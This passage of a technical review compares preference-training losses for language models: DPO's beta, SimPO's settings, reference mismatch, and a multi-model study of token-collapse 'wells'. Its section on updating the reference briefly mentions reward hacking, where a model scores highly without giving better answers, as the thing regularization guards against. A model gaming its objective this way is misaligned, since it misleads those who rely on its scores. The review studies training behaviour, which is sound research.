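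Llama 2's correlation of −0.91 between margin and logic comes from 13 runs, one for each value of $\beta$. A correlation can be strong even when one quantity barely changes, and Pollanen describes Llama 2's logic as almost flat. In the Mistral runs, the margin's correlation was +0.27 with logic, but −0.70 with format and −0.64 with negation. A wide margin was therefore a poor guide to logic in Llama 2 and to format and negation in Mistral.

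*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* gives firmer evidence that some skills can degrade more than others as the margin grows. In a small model trained with LoRA and a length-normalized DPO loss, performance on a routing task degraded most in all eight seeds. At least 96% of the margin came from making rejected answers less likely.

### The two roles of β

Pollanen calls a larger $\beta$ stronger "alignment pressure", although in the derivation of DPO a larger $\beta$ ties the model more closely to the reference. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, explains how both descriptions can be correct. The push to widen the unscaled margin $\Delta$ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, the weight that DPO gives both answers. Training starts at $\Delta=0$, where the push has size $\beta/2$. A larger $\beta$ therefore makes the push stronger at first, but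 it also makes the push fade at a smaller margin.

Kruzhilov combines the two effects by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once the push falls below some small value $\tau$. The margin at that point is

$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

If $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the push is too weak from the start and the model hardly moves. The final margin is widest at about $\beta=4.6\tau$ and shrinks beyond that. With $\tau=0.0006$, close to Kruzhilov's estimate for one set of runs, the formula gives these values:

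| $\beta$ | Push at the start | Margin where training stops (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 424 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 51 |

The formula is meant to describe the shape of the curve, not exact margins. Kruzhilov tested it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step is proportional to the gradient. The first gradients were proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of $\beta$. The final KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 nats per token at $\beta=0.002$, 0.54 at $\beta=0.01$, and close to zero at the smallest values.

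Pollanen used AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. Multiplying every gradient by $\beta$ therefore barely changes the step, unless the gradients are so tiny that a small constant in AdamW's formula dominates. Kruzhilov estimates that this constant halves the first steps at a $\beta$ of about $10^{-5}$ in one run and $7\times10^{-7}$ in another. Pollanen's smallest $\beta$, 0.0005, is far above both. A larger $\beta$ probably didn't make the early steps bigger in Pollanen's runs, but it still made the push fade sooner, so it was probably the gentler setting.

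Mistral's reported margins support this if they include the factor $\beta$, as the margins logged by common DPO software do. Dividing by $\beta$ then gives a margin of about 2,800 nats at $\beta=0.0005$, 530 at 0.01 and 83 at 0.1. Pollanen doesn't say whether the margins include $\beta$. If they don't, the runs with the smallest $\beta$ barely trained, which would be surprising with AdamW at this learning rate. Pollanen also excluded a GSM8K score of zero at $\beta=0.002$ as an evaluation failure, but a model that had moved too far to write an answer would also score zero.

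This could also reverse the meaning of Llama 2's correlation. If its reported margin includes $\beta$ and mostly grew with it, the runs with the widest margins may have stayed closest to the untrained model. Their low logic scores could then be what Llama 2 scored before training, and the runs with a small $\beta$ could have improved slightly on that. Comparing these scores with the untrained model's would test this explanation.

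Like the scaled margin, the loss is not a safe way to compare runs with different $\beta$, because it depends on $\beta$ and the margin only through their product. Kruzhilov trained one model at $\beta=0.01$ and another at $\beta=0.02$ with half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one model's KL divergence from the reference was about three times the other's, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

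### Does the order of training matter?

Pollanen also tested whether training first at a higher $\beta$ does lasting harm, using two groups of Mistral runs with five seeds each. One group trained for 200 steps at $\beta=0.01$, and the other trained for 200 steps at $\beta=0.02$ and then 200 more at $\beta=0.01$.

| Skill | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
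| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Sycophancy | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The longer sequence gave lower scores for all five seeds. For logic, a second test that uses only the ranks of the differences gave p = 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs.

Pollanen calls this hysteresis, meaning that the final state depends on the path to it, and advises against starting at a high $\beta$ and lowering it. But the second group also trained for twice as many steps, and there were no runs with 400 steps at $\beta=0.01$, so the extra 200 steps could explain the whole difference. If a larger $\beta$ is gentler under AdamW, the steps at 0.02 were also the gentler half of the sequence.

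*Capability Traps in DPO*, a conference poster with a closely matching design, also reports lasting damage after a brief period of aggressive training. It places the damage in mathematics and formatting, whereas Pollanen found it in logic and formatting. Further training can clearly leave these models worse on some probes, but there is only weak evidence that the order of the $\beta$ values causes this.

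### A narrow working range for Olmo 3

A larger experiment gives clearer evidence that too small a $\beta$ can ruin a model. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (*GAW-PO*, 2026) trained all the weights of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT on about 209,000 pairs, at seven values of $\beta$ from 0.2 down to 0.002. They measured the average score on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. DPO did best at about $\beta=0.02$, got worse quickly below that, and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. Dutulescu and colleagues call a small $\beta$ "aggressive", the reverse of Pollanen's usage.

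Dutulescu and colleagues' method, GAW-PO, reduces the downward push on tokens in the rejected answer whose gradients resemble the chosen answer's. With it, the same model averaged 47.82 at $\beta=0.002$, compared with 39.86 before preference training. They then tried a much simpler change, multiplying every rejected token's contribution by 0.489, the average weight in GAW-PO. The model trained this way averaged 45.73, so most of the collapse at $\beta=0.002$ was avoidable without identifying which tokens to protect.

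The condition $\rho R>1$ from the gradient entanglement work may explain this. Multiplying the rejected answer's push by 0.489 raises the threshold from 1 to about 2.04, so the chosen answer loses probability only if the rejected answer's gradient is more than twice as long as its own. However, this simple change scored 13 points lower than GAW-PO on the coding test HumanEval+, so it also matters which tokens training pushes down.

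The narrow range also depends on the learning rate. The sweep used a rate of $10^{-5}$, five times that of the DPO run in the main comparison, which raised the average to 41.02 with $\beta=0.1$. Dutulescu and colleagues did not repeat the sweep at the lower rate, where smaller values of $\beta$ might have been safe.

### Fragile models or unsuitable settings?

A fixed recipe may be close to one model's best settings and far from another's. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by training five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, over a grid of learning rates and $\beta$ values.

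For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best version would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. Good settings raised the model 176 points above the SFT checkpoint, and the worst left it below that checkpoint. Testing only one of the worst settings would have made the model look fragile.

Good settings did not transfer reliably even within the Qwen3 family. On chat benchmarks, nine shared settings ranked in a similar order for the 0.6B and 1.7B models, and the three larger models also had rankings similar to one another. Every rank correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72. The choice that was best for the 1.7B model on all benchmarks combined was the worst of those compared for the 4B model. For both the 8B and 14B models, the best of the nine settings on one dataset was the worst on another.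 Each setting had only one training seed, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

Results on a newer Mistral model also don't support a special value of $\beta$ near 0.01. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), Ministral-8B runs on legal data had the highest accuracy, 73.7%, at $\beta=0.1$ and the lowest, 70.1%, at $\beta=0.01$. Changing the learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ lowered accuracy by almost as much, to 70.5%.

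Pollanen's sweep therefore shows that three older base models responded differently to one short recipe. It doesn't show which is the most fragile, because the main logic test varied the learning rate only for Llama 2, whose logic barely changed. Running Mistral at a fifth of the learning rate would help explain its results. If its scores still varied widely between seeds, that would suggest that the model itself was the problem, but if they settled down, $5\times10^{-5}$ was too high for it. The same doubt applies to Mistral's fall to chance after DPO on UltraFeedback, which also came from a single setting.

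A fairer comparison would tune both the learning rate and $\beta$ for each model, then measure how far each hyperparameter can move from its best value before the model performs worse than its starting checkpoint. The search may not need full training runs. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size.

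## SimPO, the reference model and the starting checkpoint

SimPO drops the reference model, so its loss doesn't measure how far training has moved a model from its starting checkpoint. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared SimPO with DPO on four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. By Li's main measure, SimPO was the weakest preference loss on the three smaller models and lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score, but it was the best on the largest. Much of this pattern comes from how Li scored the answers, and SimPO's settings were far from the recommended ones. Llama-3 and Gemma 2 provide better evidence that SimPO can damage one model but not another.

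### Four sizes of Qwen2.5

All four models had already been instruction-tuned, although Li calls them base models. Li built the preference pairs from model-written answers to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems and used the dataset's own solutions for SFT. Every run used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a batch size of eight. Li trained all the weights of the three smaller models but used LoRA for the 7B model. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that each model answered correctly and in the expected format.

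| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 |
| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 |

Li attributes the reversal at 7B to model size. LoRA could also explain it, because only the 7B model lacked a run with full fine-tuning. Li therefore repeated the 3B runs with LoRA, and the scores hardly changed: 18.04 for SFT, 16.00 for DPO and 6.90 for SimPO. LoRA could still matter more at 7B.

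SimPO also took disproportionately long on the 7B model, at about 330 minutes compared with 12 minutes on the 3B model, which has a little under half as many parameters. Li lists the same training schedule for both. The 7B runs may have trained for more steps than listed, or they may have run much less efficiently.

### Correct answers in the wrong format

Before training, the 3B model scored a third as much as the 1.5B model, mostly because of how it formatted its answers. When Li extracted the final answers more leniently, the 3B model scored 62.93% instead of 10.69%.

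The prompts may explain why this affected the 3B model so much. Li's prompts for the 1.5B and 7B models included eight worked examples, which show the expected format. The 0.5B model's prompt had none, and Li doesn't say which prompt the 3B model received.

| Training | 3B, strict | 3B, lenient | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.69 | 62.93 | 75.82 | not reported |
| SFT | 18.04 | 44.28 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
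| DPO | 16.45 | 42.91 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| SimPO | 6.90 | 40.56 | 85.82 | 80.97 |

Format can't fully explain the 3B results, because the lenient score fell by 22 points after SimPO, 20 after DPO and 19 after SFT on correct solutions. Whatever harmed the 3B model was mostly common to all three kinds of training. The difference of about 2 points between SimPO and DPO comes from single runs and could be noise, since two DPO runs with different seeds differed by 4 points on the strict score.

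SimPO's lead at 7B also disappears under lenient scoring, where DPO beats it by 4 points and IPO (83.09) and KTO (82.49) also score higher. (KTO trains on answers labelled good or bad individually instead of in pairs.) At 1.5B, SimPO again had the lowest lenient score, 43.06 compared with 49.81 for DPO. It was therefore the weakest preference loss at all three sizes for which Li reports lenient scores, so its ranking does not reverse with model size under that scoring.

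SimPO's strict score at 7B was unexpectedly 4.9 points higher than its lenient one. The scoring software's strict method looks for a number after a fixed marker, while the lenient method takes the last number in the text. A model that gives the right answer and then keeps writing can therefore pass the strict test and fail the lenient one, so the SimPO model may often have failed to stop. Li instead attributes the gap to unusually good formatting. Failure to stop could also account for some of the lenient losses at 3B, and reading the saved outputs would settle both questions.

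The 7B comparison also rests on effectively one run per method. A bug gave every run the same data order regardless of its random seed, so the repeated runs produced identical models. Li fixed the bug and reran the 1.5B and 3B models, but not the 7B one. At 1.5B, SimPO's average dropped from 43.44 to 38.67 once the order varied. That drop is more than twice SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7B.

### A target margin of 5 nats per token

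The evidence that SimPO does worse than DPO at 1.5B is stronger. Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 other losses, five times each. SimPO averaged 38.23% and DPO averaged 49.76%, the only difference from DPO that was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But Li set SimPO's $\beta$ to 0.1, a common value for DPO, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO.

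SimPO scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, and its target is for the chosen answer to score $\gamma/\beta$ nats higher than the rejected one. The settings Meng and colleagues recommend put this target between 0.2 and 0.75 nats. Li's settings, with $\gamma=0.5$, put it at 5 nats. With a lead that large, a typical token of the chosen answer is about 148 times as likely as a typical token of the rejected one.

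Like DPO, SimPO multiplies both pushes by a weight that shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows. In SimPO, this weight is $\sigma(\gamma-\beta\times\text{lead})$. The table compares Li's settings with a recommended combination.

| Lead of the chosen answer (nats per token) | Weight, $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$ | Weight, $\beta=2.5$, $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
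| 1 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.00001 |

With Li's settings, SimPO's push to separate the two answers hardly weakens as the gap between them grows. The small $\beta$ doesn't keep the updates small, because Li used AdamW, which largely cancels the overall size of the gradient. The runs therefore compared DPO at a normal setting with SimPO at a setting that removes most of its built-in limit on widening the gap.

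The lack of a reference model doesn't explain SimPO's low score. Two other losses without a reference model, ORPO and CPO, averaged 53.89% and 51.43%, slightly above DPO. Both include an SFT term, which was likely to help on these data because SFT alone beat every preference loss in the main comparison at 1.5B. AlphaPO, a modified version of SimPO, averaged 41.68%, the second-lowest score of the 20.

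SimPO did not break the 1.5B model either. It raised the model's GSM8K score by 7.5 points, while DPO, KTO and IPO raised it by 18 to 21. On the harder MATH problems, the SimPO-trained model scored 26.72%, second among five methods whose scores were all within 0.54 points of one another. Its average on three tests of general reasoning was 59.01%, compared with 59.30% before training. Li reports no such tests for the 3B model, where they would have been most useful.

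SimPO did well when researchers tuned it. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each of eight losses. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with reference summaries. The model's summaries won 91.6% of comparisons after SimPO, 91.2% after DPO and 35.6% after SFT alone, so a 3-billion-parameter model is evidently not too small for SimPO, at least for summaries. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.6 on Arena-Hard after SFT, and further training on UltraFeedback raised its score to 21.5 with SimPO and 19.0 with DPO.

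### The same learning rate on Llama-3 and Gemma 2

A high learning rate can damage a model trained with SimPO. After Meng and colleagues released a SimPO-trained Llama-3 model, users reported that it did worse on GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Meng and colleagues then compared three learning rates, and later trained Gemma-2-9B-it at similar rates.

| Model | Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
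|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3 (released) | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 2 | $6\times10^{-7}$ | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| Gemma 2 (released) | $8\times10^{-7}$ | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| Gemma 2 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

Doubling Llama-3's learning rate from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by 9 points but lowered its GSM8K score by almost 20 and its MMLU score by 7. Anyone choosing among the three versions by AlpacaEval 2 alone would have picked the released one, which had the lowest scores on both GSM8K and MMLU.

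At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, Gemma 2 scored within 1 point of its best result on both GSM8K and MMLU. SimPO therefore did almost no harm to Gemma 2 at the same learning rate that seriously harmed the other model. But Meng and colleagues usually train each model on its own answers, so the data probably differed too, and we can't attribute the whole gap to the models.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues found in *SPO* that SimPO and CPO are more efficient to train than DPO but prone to overoptimization, in which the model gets worse as training continues to improve its objective. Their proposed method therefore adds regularization, which discourages excessive changes.

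### When the reference is not the starting checkpoint

DPO's reference model doesn't have to be the checkpoint from which training starts. The two can differ if a developer trains a model further and keeps the older checkpoint as the reference, or if the original SFT checkpoint isn't available. This is called reference mismatch, and it changes how strongly DPO trains on each pair.

If the reference and the starting checkpoint are the same, every margin starts at zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. With a mismatch, some pairs already have a large positive or negative margin. At $\beta=0.1$, a 30-nat difference has this effect:

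| Starting model's position on the pair | Scaled margin | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 nats ahead of the reference | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Same as the reference | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 30 nats behind the reference | −3 | 0.95 | 3.05 |

The pair in the last row has 20 times the weight of the pair in the first, even though the model hasn't yet trained on either. DPO gives the first pair almost no weight, as if the model had already learned it. But the margin only measures a difference between two checkpoints, so the model could be 30 nats ahead of the reference and still assign the rejected answer a higher probability.

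Such mismatches arise easily when answers are long. If both answers are 300 tokens long, the starting model only has to make each token of the chosen answer about 5% more likely than the reference does, and each token of the rejected answer about 5% less likely. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the effect. At $\beta=0.01$, the weights would be 0.43 and 0.57.

A mismatch isn't always harmful, because the extra weight may fall on pairs where the starting model needs more training. In theory, the starting point shouldn't affect the final model, since the ideal solution to the RLHF objective depends only on the reference. In practice, training stops long before that solution, and a mismatch affects which pairs get most of the updates. A quick check for a mismatch is to compare the first logged loss with 0.693, where a matched run starts. Looking at the individual margins is safer, because some mismatched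 runs could also average close to 0.693.

### Pairs that the starting model ranks wrongly

Matching the two models at the start gives every pair the same weight, including pairs that the model ranks wrongly. If the model puts the chosen answer 50 nats ahead on one pair and 50 nats behind on another, both pairs get a weight of 0.5. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that reference models often rank pairs wrongly and that DPO seldom corrects them. The equal weighting helps explain the second finding.

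SimPO does take into account how the model already ranks the two answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that SimPO can be treated as if it had a uniform reference model, which assigns every token the same probability. Because SimPO averages over tokens, this reference adds the same constant to both answers' scores and cancels out, leaving only the model's own ranking.

The same pair can therefore have a different weight in two checkpoints before training begins. Take $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=1$:

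| | Chosen (nats per token) | Rejected (nats per token) | SimPO weight | DPO weight, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | −0.8 | −1.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Checkpoint B | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

SimPO concentrates on the answer pairs that checkpoint B ranks in the wrong order, which should help correct them. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes this as SimPO's advantage in its survey of losses, because SimPO's reward ranks answers in the same order as the likelihood used in generation, and DPO's reward often doesn't.

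But that likelihood is an average per token, so it can rank answers differently from total probability. A 100-token answer at −0.5 nats per token has a total log-probability of −50, while a 40-token answer at −0.9 has −36. SimPO ranks the longer answer first, although the model is about 1.2 million times less likely to produce it.

Concentrating on wrongly ranked pairs is also risky, because SimPO pushes hardest on a pair when its label is wrong or its chosen answer is far from anything the model would write. A checkpoint with many such pairs would change more than one that already ranks most pairs correctly. SimPO's early training therefore depends more on the starting checkpoint than matched DPO's does, at least as far as the weights are concerned.

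### Why equal weights still give different results

Even under DPO with a matched reference, the starting checkpoint affects which answers gain probability. The gradient equations for the chosen and rejected answers also apply to any third answer $y$. If $g_y$ is the gradient of its log-probability and $w$ is the weight that DPO gives both answers in the pair, including the factor $\beta$, its probability changes at the rate

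$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\pi(y\mid x)=w\,\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(g_y\cdot g_c-g_y\cdot g_r\big)$$

At the first step, $w$ equals $\beta/2$ for every pair and every model. The other two factors depend on the checkpoint. The bracket is positive if the third answer's gradient overlaps more with the chosen answer's gradient than with the rejected answer's, and the change is proportional to the third answer's current probability.

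Suppose a bad answer has a probability of 0.4 under one checkpoint and 0.004 under another, and its log-probability rises at a rate of 0.1 under both. Its probability then rises at a rate of 0.04 under the first checkpoint and 0.0004 under the second. Both checkpoints could have the same margin on the training pair, but only the first would produce the bad answer noticeably more often.

A checkpoint that assigns low probabilities to the chosen and rejected answers may still be unsafe. Those answers have little probability to lose, but the training update can still change the ranking of the model's other possible outputs, as it does in the squeezing effect. The equation shows why the starting checkpoint matters, but it can't predict the final model because it has the same limits as the earlier gradient equations.

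### Updating the reference during training

A developer can also replace the reference with the current model during training. The new reference is closer to what the model now writes, but the replacement resets every margin to zero.

In the earlier example, a pair with a margin of 40 nats had a weight of 0.018 at $\beta=0.1$, so it hardly affected training. After the reset, its weight is 0.5 again, and training can widen the margin by another 40 nats. Each reference limits how far the model moves in one stage, but nothing limits the total distance over many stages. Keeping the original reference has the opposite drawback, because it holds the model near its starting point even if that checkpoint was poor.

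He et al. examine this trade-off in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. RLHF training often keeps the model close to both its initial version and its current one. Staying close to the initial version is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without giving better answers, while staying close to the current version keeps updates stable. He et al. combine the two constraints into a single objective, which becomes a weighted form of SFT. They report better results than RLHF and online preference learning on a range of benchmarks.

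### How much SFT is enough?

If the starting checkpoint matters, a developer needs to know how much SFT to do before preference training. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested different amounts on the Llama 3.1 8B base model. They trained seven SFT checkpoints on 1% to 100% of UltraChat (2,079 to 207,865 conversations), then trained each checkpoint and the base model with the same eight preference losses.

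Most of the losses reached at least 95% of their full-data AlpacaEval 2 score after SFT on 5–10% of the conversations, or about 10,000 to 21,000. Even this small amount of SFT gave much better results than starting from the base model.

Having a reference model doesn't reliably predict which losses work well from a weak starting checkpoint. When SFT used only 1–5% of the data, DPO and IPO did best, and both have a reference model. But at 3%, ASFT, which doesn't have one, beat three losses that do. ASFT scores each answer separately instead of comparing the two. Gorbatovski and colleagues also reused the settings that worked best in their main comparison, where the models had more SFT, and the weaker checkpoints might have needed different settings.

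It also matters whether SFT comes before preference training or during it. ORPO normally does both at once, starting from a base model. In another experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues used UltraFeedback for both SFT and preference training, so that a separate SFT stage would not add new data:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 |
| ORPO with its SFT term, from the base model | 14.8 |
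| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 |

A separate SFT stage helped ORPO only when Gorbatovski and colleagues removed the SFT term from the second stage. The term probably kept pulling the model towards UltraFeedback's chosen answers, which were good enough for a first stage but limited further improvement. In Li's runs on mathematics, ORPO with an SFT term had the highest average score of the 20 losses. A term that keeps the chosen answer likely may therefore be more useful when that answer is a correct solution than when it is one of many acceptable replies.

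These results are about how much SFT produces a good chat model, and preventing damage may take a different amount. Ren and Sutherland found that more SFT made the later fall in the chosen answer's probability steeper, so more SFT isn't necessarily safer. AlpacaEval 2 also doesn't test skills such as arithmetic, and Llama-3's results with SimPO show that those skills can drop far while the chat score rises. The next section covers other researchers' experiments on 17 base models, which include SimPO runs from base and SFT checkpoints of Llama and a test of whether a reference model prevents generation collapse.

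## Seventeen base models trained with a per-token ranking loss

The *ECHO* team, from the University of Tokyo, TIER IV and Huawei, trained 17 base models with the same recipe, and 14 collapsed, including the Llama-2-7B model that ended up repeating "textt". This is not a failure rate for DPO, because the recipe's loss pushes chosen and rejected answers much further apart than DPO normally does, and Llama-2-7B did not collapse when the team trained it with standard DPO.

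The loss scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, as SimPO does, but has no target margin. For a single pair it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_c-s_r)\big)\big],\qquad s=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

In the main runs, each prompt came with four answers about a driving situation, ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. The loss compares the best answer with the other three, then the second-best with the remaining two, then the last two with each other. The dataset has 5,383 of these ranked lists. The team set $\beta$ to 0.12 for about two thirds of them and between 0.18 and 0.40 for the rest, and trained with LoRA at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The base budget was three passes over the data, or 504 updates.

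### Collapse at one, three or six times the base budget

At each position in a rejected answer, training makes some tokens less likely than they were under the base model. The team added up this lost probability and measured how much of it went to a single token. If most of it did, they said a "vocabulary well" had formed. They counted a run as collapsed if it had a well or if most of its sampled answers degenerated.

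| Model | Collapsed at | Lost probability going to one token | Degenerate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1× | 89.4% | 96.0% |
| LLaMA-1-7B | 1× | 53.0% | 86.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1× | 88.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1× | 87.6% | 18.3% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1× | 95.1% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1× | 12.5% | 0%, but see below |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3× | 93.9% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3× (lowest tested) | 27.0% | 80.3% |
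| OLMo-3-7B | 3× | 93.8% | 96.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6× | 89.6% | 21.0% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 6× (3× not tested) | 99.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6× (3× not tested) | 93.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6× (3× not tested) | 93.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6× (3× not tested) | 89.6% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | not by 6× | 43.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | not by 3× | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | not by 3× | 18.4% | 15.7% |

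Llama-3.2-3B is the only model known to have survived training at six times the base budget. OLMo-2-7B survived at three times but collapsed at six. Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3-mini also survived at three times, but the team did not train them further. Phi-3-mini was already close to collapse at that point, with forms of the word "speed" dominating 39% of its samples. The team calls all 17 base models, but Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is instruction-tuned.

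Three of the 14 collapsed models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B) had formed a well, but at most 22% of their samples degenerated. Some wells appear only after the answer has ended, or produce text that keeps changing, so repetition counts miss them. Judging from the answers alone, a reader would have called 11 of the 17 models collapsed.

Repetition counts also failed to detect the failure in Gemma-2-9B, where 11 of 12 saved samples cycled through forms of the word "crash". Monitoring for a drop in the log-probability of chosen answers would not have detected it either, because that log-probability had risen by 0.62 nats.

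Llama-2-7B also collapsed onto "textt" when the team trained all of its weights, so LoRA is not the cause. In two earlier runs of this kind, a well had formed at about the same cumulative learning rate (the learning rate summed over all updates so far). The team therefore predicted that the new run would collapse between updates 200 and 300, and it collapsed at update 250.

### A shift that both answers share

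The team traced the collapse to the final hidden state $h$, from which the model predicts the next token. They fed the same rejected answers to the trained model and the base model and recorded how far the hidden state had moved at each position $t$. They split that movement into two parts:

$$h_t^{\text{trained}}-h_t^{\text{base}}=b+r_t$$

Here $b$ is the average movement over all positions and answers, which the team calls the common-mode offset, and $r_t$ is what remains at position $t$ after subtracting $b$.

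Training moved the hidden states in almost the same direction, so the movements did not cancel in the average. In six runs, the average shift for a single answer had a median cosine similarity above 0.97 with $b$. The shifts for chosen and rejected answers had similarities of 0.83 to 0.996. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shared direction after DPO on Llama-2-7B.

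A shared shift can do great damage with almost no effect on the loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. Suppose the shift makes "textt" more likely at every position. Since the probabilities at each position sum to one, every token of both the chosen and rejected answers becomes less likely. If both averages fall by the same amount, the loss does not change.

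For a small shift $\delta$, an answer's score changes by about $g_y\cdot\delta$, where

$$g_y=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\Big(W_{y_t}-\sum_v p_t(v)\,W_v\Big)$$

For each answer, $g$ is the average, over the answer's positions, of the actual token's output vector minus the mean output vector under the model's predictions. A shift $\delta$ therefore changes the gap between the two scores by $(g_c-g_r)\cdot\delta$. A small shift at right angles to $g_c-g_r$ barely changes the loss, and the learned shifts were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities of at most 0.16.

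The real shifts were not small, so the team also added each one to the base model's hidden states and measured the effect directly:

| Model and data | Chosen score (nats per token) | Rejected score | Average size of change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, driving | −65.1 | −65.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | −14.5 | −15.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | −26.0 | −27.1 | 2.7 |
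| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | −29.2 | −30.1 | 1.9 |

Random shifts of the same length changed the scores by only about 2 nats at most, so the direction matters a great deal.

The shift has little effect on the loss, which explains why nothing stops it but not why it starts. The team points out that all positions share the same weights, so an update meant for one token also changes the hidden states at other positions. SFT on the chosen answers alone also produced a shared shift, though it raised no token's score by more than 3.4 nats. Some shared shift therefore seems to be a normal result of fine-tuning, and the ranking loss makes it larger and turns it towards particular tokens.

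### When one token takes over

The score of token $v$ is the dot product of its output vector $W_v$ and the hidden state, so adding $b$ to every hidden state adds $W_v\cdot b$ to that score at every position. The token with the largest $W_v\cdot b$ is the candidate for a well.

At first, this has almost no visible effect, because the base models scored the eventual well tokens 17 to 39 nats below their top choices, and a token has to close that whole gap before it ranks first. In the made-up example below, the gap is 20 nats, and the full shift raises the rare token's score by 25 nats more than the top token's.

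| Share of the shift applied | Gain (nats) | Rare token compared with the base model's top token |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 485 million times less likely |
| 50% | 12.5 | 1,808 times less likely |
| 75% | 18.75 | 3.5 times less likely |
| 100% | 25 | 148 times more likely |

Halfway through the shift, the token is over 200,000 times more likely relative to the top token than it was at the start, but it would still hardly ever appear, and it comes to dominate only in the last quarter. The team defines the dose as the gain divided by the gap, so the token overtakes the top token at a dose of 1. In real runs, wells typically went from leading at under 10% of rejected positions to leading at most of them within 100 to 300 updates.

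The squeezing effect can't explain this, because it moves probability to tokens that the model already favours.

Across 510 snapshots taken during training, no well ranked first at a majority of positions while the median dose was below 1. This follows partly from the definition of dose, which equals 1 at the point where $b$ alone would put the token first. But it also shows that $r_t$, the position-specific part of the movement, did not create these wells by itself.

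A dose above 1 does not guarantee a well, though. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median dose for the subword "e" reached 2.75, but "e" led at only 29% of rejected positions after training. By comparison, the wells in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B led at 80% and 83%.

In seven of nine models, the eventual well token was among the eight most boosted tokens before it took over, in one case 1,200 updates earlier. This could serve as a warning during training, but the team only looked for it in completed runs.

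### Four tests of the cause

To show that the shift causes the collapse, and doesn't just accompany it, the team changed it directly.

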